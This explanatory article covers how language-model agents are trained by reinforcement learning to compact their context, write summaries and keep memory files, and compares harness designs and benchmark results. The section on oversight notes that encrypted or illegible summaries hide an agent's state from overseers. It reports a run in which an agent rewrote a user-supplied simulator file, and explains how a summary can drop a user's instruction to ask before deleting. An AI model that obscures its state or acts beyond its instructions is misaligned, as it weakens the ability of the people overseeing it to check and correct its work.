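# Training language model agents to manage their own context through compaction and memory files

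## What compaction and memory files are, and why models are trained to use them

A language model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or web search, to work on a task over many steps. At each step, the model can read only a limited amount of text. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Long tasks produce more text than the window holds, so some of it must be removed for the agent to continue.

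The most common solution is compaction, which replaces most of the agent's history with something shorter, usually a summary, and lets the agent continue from there. Many agents also keep memory files, which they write and later read to recover information that is no longer in their context. For some years, developers got both behaviours mostly through prompts that asked for a summary or told the model where to keep its notes. Since 2025, some developers have also trained models to do these things, so the contents of those models' summaries now depend partly on which summaries led to finished tasks during training.

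### One agent at work

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a shop's invoices are sometimes a cent off and fix the problem, and tells it to ask before deleting anything. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), by the engineers of the coding agent Pi, follows such a session request by request.

The model retains nothing between requests, so the program around it, the harness, sends everything each time: general instructions, descriptions of the tools, any project files with standing instructions, and the conversation so far. The model responds with a tool call, such as a command that runs the shop's tests. The harness executes the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The output shows a failing test, so the model's next call opens the file with the rounding code. Edits and further tests follow, and every step adds text. Anthropic's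 *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent by this cycle, as a model using tools in a loop.

Eventually a request is too long, and the model's provider rejects it. The user could start a new conversation, but would lose every decision and half-finished piece of work in the old one. Pi compacts the conversation instead. Its harness keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens (5 to 20 turns) unchanged and has a language model summarize everything older, with sections for the goal, the progress and the key decisions. The summary then replaces the older history. If the window holds 200,000 tokens, the instructions and tool descriptions take up 15,000, and the summary takes up 2,000, the invoice agent resumes with 37,000 tokens of context and has 163,000 free.

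Context replacement is the moment when the harness removes the old context and the agent resumes from what remains. The edited code is still on disk and the last few turns are kept word for word, but the two repairs that the agent tried and abandoned in the first hour, and the test output that showed why they failed, are lost unless the summary mentions them. The user's sentence about deletions can be lost in the same way. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the context from the system prompt, the summary and at most the last two turns, so the user's original request survives only in the summary's wording. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, resumes from a summary and the five files it accessed most recently. In the standard procedure that *RECAP* (2026) sets out, when the window fills a second time, the model summarises a text that already contains the first summary,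 so a detail lasts only if every new summary includes it.

Compaction does not rewrite a memory file. Suppose that the invoice agent, before its context window fills, writes in a file named NOTES.md that the code rounds twice, once for the tax and again for the total, and that correcting only the first breaks refunds. After its context is replaced, it opens the file and reads the line exactly as it wrote it. This works only if the agent wrote the line and the file is loaded again. A harness puts the summary into the next context automatically, but a file stays on disk until the agent or the harness loads it. The file also remains after a session (one period of use) ends and the harness discards the context. Anthropic gives the example of Claude playing the video game Pokémon. Over thousands of steps, the model kept counts of its training progress, maps of the regions it had explored and notes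 on which attacks worked. After each context reset, it read the notes and continued playing.

### How training changes what the model writes

Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm makes the outputs of good attempts more probable. The model under training is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible output. When the harness prompts the model for a summary of the invoice work, the policy might give a probability of 0.3 to summaries that mention the trouble with refunds and 0.7 to summaries that omit it. A run is one attempt at the task, from the first instruction to the final result. An outcome reward scores only that result, for example 1 if the shop's tests pass and 0 if they fail. The advantage is how much better or worse an output turned out than expected. Training raises the output's probability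 if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Let the policy make four runs at the invoice task, of which only the first passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. If that average serves as the expectation, the advantage of run $i$ is

$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

where $R_i$ is the run's reward and $\bar{R}$ the average. The first run gets 0.75 and each of the others −0.25. Suppose also that the first run's summary was the only one to mention refunds. Training now makes that summary more probable, along with everything else the policy wrote in the run. Nobody has told the model that failed repairs belong in a summary. If summaries that include them precede passing tests more often over many tasks, the habit grows anyway.

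The method is crude. In the same example, a useless paragraph in the first summary gets 0.75 like the rest, and an excellent summary gets −0.25 if the run failed for some other reason. *RECAP* objects for this reason that the outcome reward is an indirect and noisy signal about any single compaction.

Two algorithms estimate the expected reward in different ways. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from the text so far, and an output's advantage depends on how much better or worse things later turn out than the critic predicted. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no critic. Instead, the policy attempts the same task several times, as in the invoice example, and the algorithm scores each run against the others in its group. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding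 agent this way, giving every token the model generated in a run, including the summary, the same advantage. Li and colleagues chose PPO, partly because compaction makes some runs far longer than others and GRPO can't score a group until its slowest run finishes.

### Why prompting seemed insufficient

After a summary replaces the context, the agent works from what the summary kept. Li and colleagues argue that if the summary omits a file path, an error message or a failed command, the next steps can go wrong even when the model is otherwise capable. To test how much this matters, they used Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash for all the coding and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. They ran the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with automated tests for the repairs. It solved 49.0% of the tasks with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own summaries, and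 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B. The runs averaged only about one summary each.

That is a large effect for one piece of text per run, though the scores should be interpreted with care. All three are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with the 200-task sample Li and colleagues use in their main evaluation. On 200 tasks, the best and worst summarisers are 13 tasks apart, while the two weaker ones are only 3 apart, a gap that could easily be chance. The summary instruction also asks for plausible next steps, so a model that is better at programming could hand over a better diagnosis as well as a better record, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

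Ordinary reinforcement learning does not include compaction. A run stops when the context window is full, so the model's reward never depends on a summary of its earlier work. The model can summarise because it has read many summaries, but nothing in those runs penalised it for leaving out a detail it would need later, such as an error message that matters forty steps on.

Anthropic advises developers to tune the summary prompt on long, complicated records of agent work, first until it catches every relevant detail and then until it drops the superfluous ones. It also warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance appears only later. A prompt writer has to foresee such details by category ("include unresolved bugs"), while an outcome reward reflects their absence in each case, though noisily. Li and colleagues don't grade the summaries separately for a related reason,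 which is that a hand-made measure of quality may miss details the agent will later need. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush at the code-editor company Cursor, offers some direct evidence that training can work better than prompting. It reports that their trained model did better on Cursor's own benchmark than a long, carefully tuned summary prompt, with much shorter summaries.

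An agent without special training can still write notes and summaries when prompted, so the case for training depends on how much it improves them. According to Anthropic, Claude took notes while playing Pokémon without any prompting about how to structure its memory. Anthropic has not said whether training had prepared the model for this, so the example is weak evidence either way.

A larger context window is the other obvious alternative. Li and colleagues object that it adds cost and that models use long texts less well. Anthropic calls the second problem "context rot", meaning that a model recalls what is in its window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. This second objection is now somewhat weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test of finding planted items in texts of between 512,000 and one million tokens, the score rose from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 96.3% for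 the September 2026 model. However, retrieving planted items is a narrow skill, and a larger window still fills up. The developers with the largest windows still use compaction.

### Which models developers have trained this way

Language models managed their own context before they were trained to do so. MemGPT (Packer et al., 2023) had a model call functions to move text between its context window and outside storage, somewhat as an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk. Li and colleagues count it among the works which showed that an agent can run for longer if it compresses its history or stores it elsewhere, but they note that most such systems added compaction only at inference time. They date the first attempts to include it in training to 2025. Of these, SUPO applied GRPO to runs with managed context, while ReSum trained on runs divided by summaries but did not train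 the summariser. The literature has grown quickly since, and *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a general move from hand-designed rules to reinforcement learning for deciding what stays in an agent's context.

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max*, published on 19 November 2025, describes the programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model compacts its session whenever it nears the context limit and repeats this until the task is finished. OpenAI reported that the model could work coherently over millions of tokens and that it worked on a task for more than 24 hours in internal tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), dated a day earlier, uses the same wording about training. The announcement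 does not describe the training method, and its benchmark scores do not isolate the effect of this training. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 77.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, but OpenAI ran the newer model at a higher reasoning effort.

OpenAI then extended compaction training beyond its specialised coding models. Its *Using GPT-5.4* describes that model as the "first mainline model trained to support compaction", and 9to5Mac (2026) carried the same statement on the release day, 5 March. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 for compaction even though the model could read up to a million tokens at once, five times the window in the invoice example.

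Two other developers, Cursor and Z.ai, have said more about how they did it. Cassano and Rush describe training Cursor's coding model Composer with reinforcement learning in which each long run includes the model's own summaries, so training rewards those too. Li and colleagues, three of whom did the work as interns at Z.ai, say in one sentence that the company used CompactionRL in the reinforcement learning for GLM-5.2, an open model it released in 2026. They publish results for two smaller models but not for the effect on GLM-5.2 itself. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the training methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed, so the paper adds a detail that the article lacked. The research firm SemiAnalysis also names reinforcement learning with compaction among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3, but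 its account is second-hand.

Developers can offer compaction without training a model for it. Any developer can write a harness that asks a model for a summary, and Pi does this with whatever model the user has chosen. Anthropic sells compaction, the clearing of old tool results, and file-based memory as features of its API. Its guide to context engineering explains how to use compaction and file-based memory, and its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) covers the memory functions of Claude Code. Neither document discusses training, so neither is evidence for or against Anthropic training its models for these uses.

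OpenAI has been less explicit about whether it trained its current models to use compaction than it was for GPT-5.4. *Using GPT-6* lists compaction, which GPT-5.6 also supported, among the new models' functions, but it mentions training when discussing a different skill, delegating work to other agents. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alternative to repeated summaries, because each compaction can leave out details such as why a repair failed. In Codex, the model can keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for anything the notes missed. This was an experimental setting at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. Given the two earlier models, it is natural to assume that OpenAI trained Astra to take such notes, but OpenAI did not say so in the announcement.

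### What people who oversee an agent need to know

An overseer may have to work from the same summaries and notes as the agent. Cassano and Rush reproduce a complete summary from a run in which Composer had to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor. The user had supplied the simulator, a file named vm.js, and left the agent to figure out the rest. The summary reduces more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000, in plain English under clear headings. It lists what still fails and records that the agent had rewritten the way vm.js handles memory. Someone who had meant the simulator to stay unchanged could quickly learn this from the summary.

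People may not always be able to read an agent's notes. Pi stores its summaries as plain text, but users couldn't read an encrypted summary. Training with an outcome reward also reinforces finished work whether or not a person can follow the notes behind it. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 warns of spacing and grammar errors in the messages that agents send each other, and suggests a prompt to keep those messages legible.

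The Doom summary looks frank, but people would need the full record of the run to check whether it lists every change to vm.js. The harness has already removed most of that record from the agent's context, and whether a copy exists elsewhere depends on the developer.

Users of Claude Code once had to press a key to save something to the agent's memory, which persists across sessions. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that Claude now automatically saves what is relevant to the work and to the user. A note saved in one session can therefore affect a later one, even if the user never asked for it to be kept.

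## Choosing what the agent carries into its next context

Before training an agent to write better notes to itself, a developer has to decide what form the old context will take after it is replaced, when to replace it, which model writes the new text, and which parts the harness copies word for word. Training can improve the agent's summaries within these choices, but the agent won't learn to look up an old test result if the harness gives it no access to one.

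### The arithmetic of a replacement

Suppose the harness compacts the invoice agent's context at 90,000 tokens. The system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's instruction take up 5,000 tokens and never change. The harness also keeps the latest 4,000 tokens of work, the recent tail, word for word. A summary of 1,000 tokens replaces the rest, which is 90,000 − 5,000 − 4,000 = 81,000 tokens. The agent resumes at 5,000 + 1,000 + 4,000 = 10,000 tokens and can add 80,000 more before the next compaction. After $n$ compactions, it can have handled

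$$T + n\,(T - F - S - R)$$

tokens, where $T$ is the trigger, $F$ the fixed text, $S$ the summary and $R$ the recent tail. Three compactions give 90,000 + 3 × 80,000 = 330,000 tokens. In CompactionRL, Li and colleagues also allow three compactions per run, and they put the resulting budget at up to four times the peak context length. The factor in the example is about 3.7, because each new context starts with 10,000 tokens already in it.

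Each summary has to cover more work than the last. At the third compaction, a 1,000-token summary covers 241,000 tokens of earlier work, and the model writing it has access to the oldest 161,000 only through the previous summary.

Compaction also has a cost that token counts don't show. Providers charge less for the opening part of a request if it exactly matches the opening of an earlier request, because they can reuse stored computation. Earendil points out that compaction breaks this match right after the tool descriptions, so the provider must recompute everything that follows, including the unchanged recent tail. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that compaction pays for itself only if the old history is more than ten times as long as its summary. In the paper's search experiments, the history was 20 to 80 times as long.

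### Summaries, deletions and folded subtasks

A text summary can combine findings from many steps and record why the agent abandoned an idea. Any model can continue from it, but it may omit something that matters later.

A harness can delete old tool results, leaving a short placeholder for each, instead of writing a summary. The agent's reasoning and commands stay in the context. The invoice agent would still see that it ran the refund tests and what it concluded from them. If it needed the full output, it would have to run the tests again.

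*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared this simple deletion method with model-written summaries on SWE-bench Verified, using five model configurations. Deletion halved the cost relative to an agent that kept everything, and agents using it solved as many tasks as those using summaries, or slightly more. A hybrid of the two methods cost 7% less than deletion alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

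Li, Zhang and colleagues found something similar on web search tasks with an even cruder rule, which kept only the last three turns of the trajectory. Averaged over three benchmarks, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 41.2% with this rule and 41.5% with summaries triggered at the same point. Two larger models also scored about the same with either method. None of these models had been trained specifically for these summaries, so the results provide a baseline for judging trained ones.

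*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) organises the agent's history around subtasks, using two tools called branch and return. The invoice agent could open a branch with the instruction "find every place where the code rounds a price", then search the code and read files inside it. When it called the return tool, the harness would remove all those steps and add only the agent's closing message to the main thread, for instance the names of two files and the lines that round. The main thread up to the branch stays the same, so the provider can reuse its stored computation for that part. The agent can't open a branch inside another branch.

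Sun and colleagues trained the 36-billion-parameter model Seed-OSS-36B to work this way, with 32,768 tokens of active context and up to ten branches. It answered 62.0% of 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and solved 58.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The same base model reached 52.7% and 55.0% when trained by reinforcement learning to work with summaries in a window of the same size. After training, it reached 54.0% and 57.4% with a 327,680-token window and no compaction.

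Folding accounts for only part of that lead, because the folding agent also had a richer training signal. When Sun and colleagues trained it with ordinary GRPO, as they had the summarising agent, it scored 56.7% on the questions and 56.4% on the coding tasks. It then led the summarising agent by six questions out of 150 and seven coding tasks out of 500, which is weak evidence at best that folding works better.

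The richer signal penalizes particular tokens. If the main thread grows past half the context limit, its tokens receive a penalty of 1, except in turns that open a branch. The algorithm subtracts this penalty from the outcome reward, with a minimum of 0, so the penalized tokens in a successful run are treated as if the run had failed, and the penalty has no effect in a failed run. If a small language model judges that a branch has strayed from its subtask, the branch's tokens receive a penalty of 0.2. If a tool call fails, the tokens in that turn receive a penalty of 1.

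Without these penalties, training with an outcome reward alone taught the agent to answer more questions but made it worse at managing its context. On BrowseComp-Plus, the average main thread grew from 12,195 to 22,285 tokens under ordinary GRPO, and the share of runs that finished within the context limit fell from 81% to 74%. With the penalties, the main thread shrank to 7,752 tokens and 94% of runs finished within the limit.

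Folding suits work that divides into separate subtasks. But the closing message is still a summary, so when the branch is removed from context, the agent loses any detail the message left out.

### Memory files and searchable logs

Memory files preserve only what the agent chose to save, but a harness can save everything. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) built such a system, GrepMem, on top of SUPO's summaries. The harness adds every message, tool call and tool result to a plain-text log. When the context fills, the model writes a summary and resumes from the system prompt, the task and that summary. From then on, it can also search the log with a tool named after grep, a Unix program that finds lines matching a pattern. The tool returns ten matching lines at a time, with some surrounding text, or only counts the matches. The invoice agent could search for "refund"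 and read the original error message even if no summary had mentioned it.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B separately under each of five strategies, using the same data, the same form of GRPO and a window of 32,768 tokens. Under one strategy, the agent keeps everything and stops when the window is full. It failed almost completely on the tests below. The other four strategies were SUPO's summaries, deleting old tool results, GrepMem, and a version of MemGPT. The MemGPT agent has a notepad of up to 4,000 characters that always stays in its context, a store for longer notes and a search tool for old messages. The table gives each strategy's accuracy in per cent and the tokens it used per ContextBench stream.

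| Strategy | BCP-Multi, before training | BCP-Multi, after training | ContextBench exact values, after | ContextBench log entries, after | Tokens per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPO's summaries | 45.2 | 38.1 | 13.9 | 6.6 | 2.11 million |
| Deleting old results | 18.6 | 34.8 | 20.7 | 6.6 | 2.41 million |
| MemGPT-style notes and search | 34.4 | 39.9 | 99.9 | 50.0 | 8.60 million |
| GrepMem | 40.9 | 46.9 | 97.4 | 95.3 | 2.51 million |

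In ContextBench, the agent receives between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of records or service logs before it sees any of the 24 questions about them. Some questions require an exact value, while others require the agent to find or count particular log entries. This design largely explains why GrepMem scores 95–97% while summaries and deletion score at most 21%. A short summary can't hold thousands of arbitrary values, and the agent can't guess which ones the questions will concern. GrepMem already scored 93.9% on exact values and 75.0% on log entries before training, so most of its advantage came from having the log. Training helped mainly with the questions about log entries.

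In BCP-Multi, the agent knows its three research questions from the start and answers them together at the end. The trained GrepMem agent beat the trained SUPO agent by 8.8 percentage points, but this is weaker evidence than the ContextBench result. Before training, SUPO led GrepMem by 4.3 points, and the trained GrepMem agent was only 1.7 points better than the untrained SUPO agent. SUPO still scored 42.9% at the evaluation just before the reported one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that scores at single checkpoints move by several points, and their confidence intervals cover variation between test items but not between training runs.

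The log adds little when a summary can hold what matters. In another test, AMA-Bench, the model is streamed the record of an agent's work and then answers questions about it, often about causes or changes of state. After training, GrepMem scored 0.9 points higher than SUPO on this test but used 2.3 times as many tokens, with about 19 searches per record. On BCP-Multi, it needed only 6% more tokens than SUPO. MemGPT, which uses notes and search, was slightly better than GrepMem at looking up exact values, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens on ContextBench and failed half the questions about log entries.

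The comparison covers one model with nine billion parameters. The search also matches words rather than meanings, so if the invoice agent searches for "rounding", it will miss a log line that contains only "truncated to two decimals". A complete log also keeps any passwords or customer data that passed through the context, and Yang and colleagues advise developers to control access to the log and set rules for how long they keep it.

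### State that only the provider can read

OpenAI and xAI also offer a form of compaction in which the developer receives an encrypted block of data. In its developer guide, OpenAI describes this block as carrying "key prior state and reasoning" and as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The developer's program stores the block and sends it back with the next request.

According to OpenAI, if a developer has added tools during the conversation, automatic compaction saves their descriptions in the compaction item so the model can keep calling them. For tools on remote servers, it saves the server's label, and the developer has to supply the address and credentials again. When the developer requests compaction explicitly, the item doesn't include the added tools' descriptions, so the program could lose a tool that automatic compaction would have kept.

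The user's own words may remain readable after compaction. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces earlier documentation stating that the service kept every user message word for word and replaced the model's messages, tool calls, results and reasoning with an encrypted item. The example response in OpenAI's reference page *Compact conversation* also has an ordinary message beside the encrypted item. However, the current guide states only that the new context "can also include retained items from the previous window". Developers who need a reliable copy of the user's instructions should keep their own.

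Neither the user nor the developer can read the encrypted item. OpenAI's systems can presumably decrypt it, since its models continue from it, but this doesn't show which people at the company can see the contents. The decrypted item may not be ordinary prose. OpenAI's guide sometimes calls it a summary, which suggests text, but the earlier documentation described it as preserving the model's "latent understanding".

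xAI's service works in a similar way. xAI's *Context Compaction* lists system prompts, attached files, earlier reasoning and a condensed record of the turns among the things that its item preserves. The service drops the exact tool output. Customers can store the item, but it is "only meaningful when sent back to xAI's API".

An encrypted item can carry reasoning that a provider doesn't want to show its customers, and it saves the developer from designing a summary, but it makes the customer dependent on the provider. Someone using Pi, by contrast, can switch to another company's model halfway through the invoice work and continue from the same plain-text summary. They can also correct a wrong file name in the summary before the agent acts on it.

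### When to compact

Most harnesses compact the context when it reaches a fixed length. That length has to leave room for the summary, so CompactionRL's harness compacts when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, which is also the longest response it allows. But several large tool results can arrive in one turn and push the context past the limit. GrepMem's harness handles this by dropping the oldest turns until the request for a summary fits. The summariser never receives those turns, but they remain in GrepMem's log.

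A length trigger takes little compute and is predictable, but it can interrupt the agent in the middle of a calculation. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics by checking a small model's answer before and after each of twelve scheduled summaries. The answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. If the harness had skipped every summary when the current answer was already correct, the score would have risen from 41.4% to 52.9%. A real harness can't do this because it has no access to the correct answer, but the difference suggests that timing matters a great deal.

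SelfCompact lets the model decide when to compact, without training it to do so. At regular intervals, the harness adds a question to the context about whether to compact, along with a short list of conditions. The model should answer yes if it has finished a subtask or is close to an answer, and no if it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It has to quote evidence from its own work for each condition. If it answers no, the harness deletes the question and the reply from the context before the agent continues.

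On three search benchmarks, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 36.6% without compaction, 41.5% with a fixed trigger that summarised at 30% of the context window, and 46.4% with SelfCompact, which gives the model a list of conditions for when to summarise. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the list and left the timing to the model, the average was 41.0%, no better than with the fixed trigger. Without the list, some of the other models rarely used the summarising tool or used it at bad moments.

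SelfCompact's savings were smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes results as good as or better than fixed-interval summaries "at a fraction of the token cost", but on the search tasks the large savings were relative to an agent with no compaction. With GLM-4.7-Flash, a question cost 13 cents without compaction, 5 cents with the fixed trigger and 7 cents with SelfCompact. SelfCompact also tended to compact before 30% of the window was full, so an earlier fixed trigger might have achieved part of the gain.

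Training can also teach an agent when to summarise. In *Self-Sum*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat summarising as an action that the agent can choose at each step, alongside its ordinary tools. They first show the model examples of summarising, then use reinforcement learning to refine when it summarises and what it writes, while discouraging unnecessary summaries. The trained agent summarised rarely and at meaningful points, and it outperformed agents that followed fixed rules.

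A model that controls the timing may still wait too long. *AutoCompact* combines the two approaches by letting a coding agent compact whenever it chooses and forcing a compaction if the context reaches a set length. When compaction was forced at 16,000 tokens for both, the trained agent did better than its untrained base model. Learning to compact early also helped in a 256,000-token window that no run came close to filling, apparently because old error messages and abandoned theories can distract a model.

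### Which model writes the summary

If the acting model writes the summary, the harness can add the request for it to the end of the existing conversation. The provider has already processed that conversation, so it only has to process the new instruction and generate the summary. The model also has its full working context when it selects what to keep, and one training process can improve both the work and the summaries.

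The acting model may fail to write a summary when asked, though. When Yang and colleagues asked their untrained model for one in the MemGPT setup and left its tools available, it called a memory tool instead in about a third of cases. They fixed this by disabling the tools for the summary request.

Pi sends the old messages to a summariser in a separate request with its own system prompt. This gives up the stored computation but lets a different model write the summary. xAI suggests a smaller or faster model to developers who compact often. Following that advice can mean the agent solves fewer tasks, because the choice of summariser alone can change how many it solves, as in the CompactionRL experiments. A developer can also train a summariser separately from the agents that use it. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summariser this way for five different models.

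### What stays word for word

The least a harness can keep is the system prompt, but it has to decide whether the user's instruction also stays. The two published designs here make different choices. In *RECAP*, the new context is

$$\tilde{h}_t = (I,\; m_t,\; a_{t-k}, o_{t-k}, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where $I$ is the system prompt together with the task instruction, $m_t$ is the summary, and the remaining terms are the agent's last $k$ responses and the results that followed them. CompactionRL rebuilds the context as

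$$\bar{h}_t = s \oplus u_{\text{resume}}(S_t) \oplus (z_{t-k+1}, \ldots, z_t)$$

where $s$ is the system prompt alone, $S_t$ is the summary, $u_{\text{resume}}$ is a fixed message into which the harness inserts it, and each $z$ is a response with its result. The symbol $\oplus$ joins the pieces. The user's instruction is part of the history before compaction, but has no term of its own in this formula.

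The invoice agent's user asked it to fix the invoices and to check before deleting anything. Under *RECAP*, the agent rereads that request in the user's own words after every context replacement. CompactionRL's summary prompt calls for the original goal, so the repair task will probably survive there too. But if the summary shortens the request to "fix rounding in invoices", the agent loses the instruction to check before deleting, and it can't recover that instruction in the next summary because the original request is no longer in its context.

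Keeping the user's first instruction usually takes little space. A 200-token instruction would take up 2% of the 10,000 tokens with which the agent in the earlier example resumes. It takes far more if the user has pasted a 30,000-token error log into the first message. Keeping only the first instruction can also mislead the agent if the user later changed the task, so a harness for long conversations needs to preserve later corrections too. Pi has no special rule for the first instruction and summarizes it with the other old messages once it falls outside the recent tail.

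The recent tail preserves the exact details of the latest work, such as an error message the agent has just received. CompactionRL never separates a tool call in the tail from its result. *RECAP* keeps only one step in its experiments. GrepMem and SelfCompact keep no recent steps, so the summary has to cover even the latest one.

### The forms compared

These forms can be combined. GrepMem, for example, uses both a summary and a log. The table lists the log as an addition to summaries because Yang and colleagues measured its cost that way.

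| Form | Cost | What the agent can lose | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text summary | One extra output per replacement, and recomputation of the text after it | Anything the writer omits, with further losses at each new summary | Anyone with access to the session, if the harness stores plain text |
| Deletion of old tool results | No summary to write; half the cost of keeping everything in Lindenbauer and colleagues' tests | The results themselves, unless the agent can obtain them again | Anyone with access to the session; the remaining text is original |
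| Folded subtask | A closing message per branch, and training if the model branches badly | Steps and findings that the closing message omits | Anyone with access to the session |
| Memory file | Tokens for writing the file and reading it again | Anything the agent doesn't save or doesn't look up | Anyone with access to the file |
| Summary with a searchable log | From 5% fewer to 130% more tokens than SUPO's summaries in Yang and colleagues' tests | Nothing from the log, but a search can miss the right line | Anyone with access to the log, which may be very long |
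| Encrypted provider state | One compaction pass, and dependence on one provider | Unknown to the customer | The provider's systems; not the user or developer |

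## Training on runs that contain summaries

If the harness compacts the context during training, a run can continue after the context window fills, and its reward then depends partly on the summaries the agent writes.

### From the first command to the update

Suppose the invoice agent writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning and commands before its context reaches the compaction trigger. This count excludes tool output, which fills most of the window, because the model didn't write it. The harness prompts the same model for a summary, and it writes one of 1,000 tokens. The harness then replaces the old context with the summary and whatever else its design keeps. The agent writes another 5,000 tokens and finishes, the shop's tests pass, and the run earns a reward of 1.

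This run has three segments: work, a summary, and more work. The training program has to calculate each token's probability from the context the model had when it wrote that token. The model wrote the last 5,000 tokens without access to the first 6,000, so the program can't treat the run as one continuous text. *AutoCompact* therefore starts a new training sequence wherever the harness has rewritten the beginning of the context. The first 6,000 tokens and the summary can share a sequence because the summary request only extends the existing context, but the last 5,000 tokens need their own.

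Because the tests passed, the update makes the summary more probable, along with the work before and after it. The methods below use only the reward for the whole run, though later methods such as FoldAct and RECAP add a separate signal for the summary.

Several projects trained parts of this procedure in 2025. In MemAgent, the model reads a long document piece by piece and overwrites a working memory after each piece. ReSum leaves the summariser untrained. MEM1 merges each new observation into an internal state of constant size, but its training joins the whole history into one sequence. *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore questions whether MEM1 can learn from runs longer than the model's reliable window.

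### SUPO's gradient

Lu and colleagues developed SUPO, a method that trains an agent on its work and its summaries together. They show that training software built for ordinary runs needs few changes to do this.

Let $s_1$ be the task prompt, $s_t$ the context at step $t$, and $a_t$ what the model writes there, whether a tool call, a summary or the final answer. The probability of a whole run is

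$$P_\theta(\text{run}) = \mu(s_1)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of drawing this task, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $P$ describes how the next context arises from the current one. Usually the next context is the old one plus the model's output and the tool's result. After a summary, the harness discards everything except the task prompt and the summary, so $s_{t+1} = (s_1, a_t)$. Compaction is thus a rule inside $P$, and $P$ doesn't depend on the model's parameters.

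Training should raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the products above into sums. The terms for $\mu$ and $P$ then disappear because they don't contain $\theta$. This leaves

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the reward for the run. If the model wrote summaries at steps $t_1, \ldots, t_I$, and we set $t_0 = 0$ and $t_{I+1} = T$, the same sum splits at those steps:

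$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{i=1}^{I+1}\;\sum_{t=t_{i-1}+1}^{t_i}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Each inner sum covers one context, from the first tool call after a compaction to the summary that ends it, or to the final answer in the last context. A standard training program can process it as an ordinary short run whose prompt happens to include the previous summary. (The theorem as Lu and colleagues print it puts the summary's term inside the inner sum, which would count it once for every tool call. Their proof contains the form above.)

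The formula also shows why an outcome reward is a noisy signal about a single summary. Training can change the summary's probability only in the context where the model writes it. The summary is fixed input in the next context, so only the common factor $R$ links it to the steps it made possible.

### How SUPO compares runs

SUPO follows GRPO. The model attempts each task eight times, and every token in a run, in all its contexts, gets the same advantage:

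$$\hat{A}^j = \frac{R^j - \text{mean}(R^1,\ldots,R^8)}{\text{std}(R^1,\ldots,R^8)}$$

The average reward has to be taken over runs rather than contexts. Suppose that, of the four invoice runs from earlier, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one needed two summaries and therefore three contexts, while the others each failed within one context. Averaged over runs, the mean reward is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the successful run gets an advantage of 1.73. Averaged over contexts, the success appears three times among six, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 and the advantage falls to 1. Long successful runs, where the summaries mattered most, would then have less influence on training.

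In SUPO, Lu and colleagues also exclude from the update any run that reaches the limit on steps or summaries before giving an answer. Such a run receives no reward, so ordinary training would make everything in it less likely, including summaries that had kept the right facts.

The experiments compared SUPO with GRPO on two kinds of task. In CodeGym, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to solve programming problems by calling supplied functions one at a time, without writing code. The SUPO agent had a context of about 4,000 tokens and could summarize up to seven times, while the GRPO agent had a single context of 32,000 tokens. On BrowseComp-Plus, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct answered research questions in a context of 64,000 tokens, with up to two summaries under SUPO and none under GRPO.

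| Training | CodeGym, % solved | BrowseComp-Plus, % correct | Tool calls per BrowseComp-Plus run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no summaries | 44.5 | 39.0 | 6.7 |
| SUPO | 47.7 | 53.0 | 19.2 |
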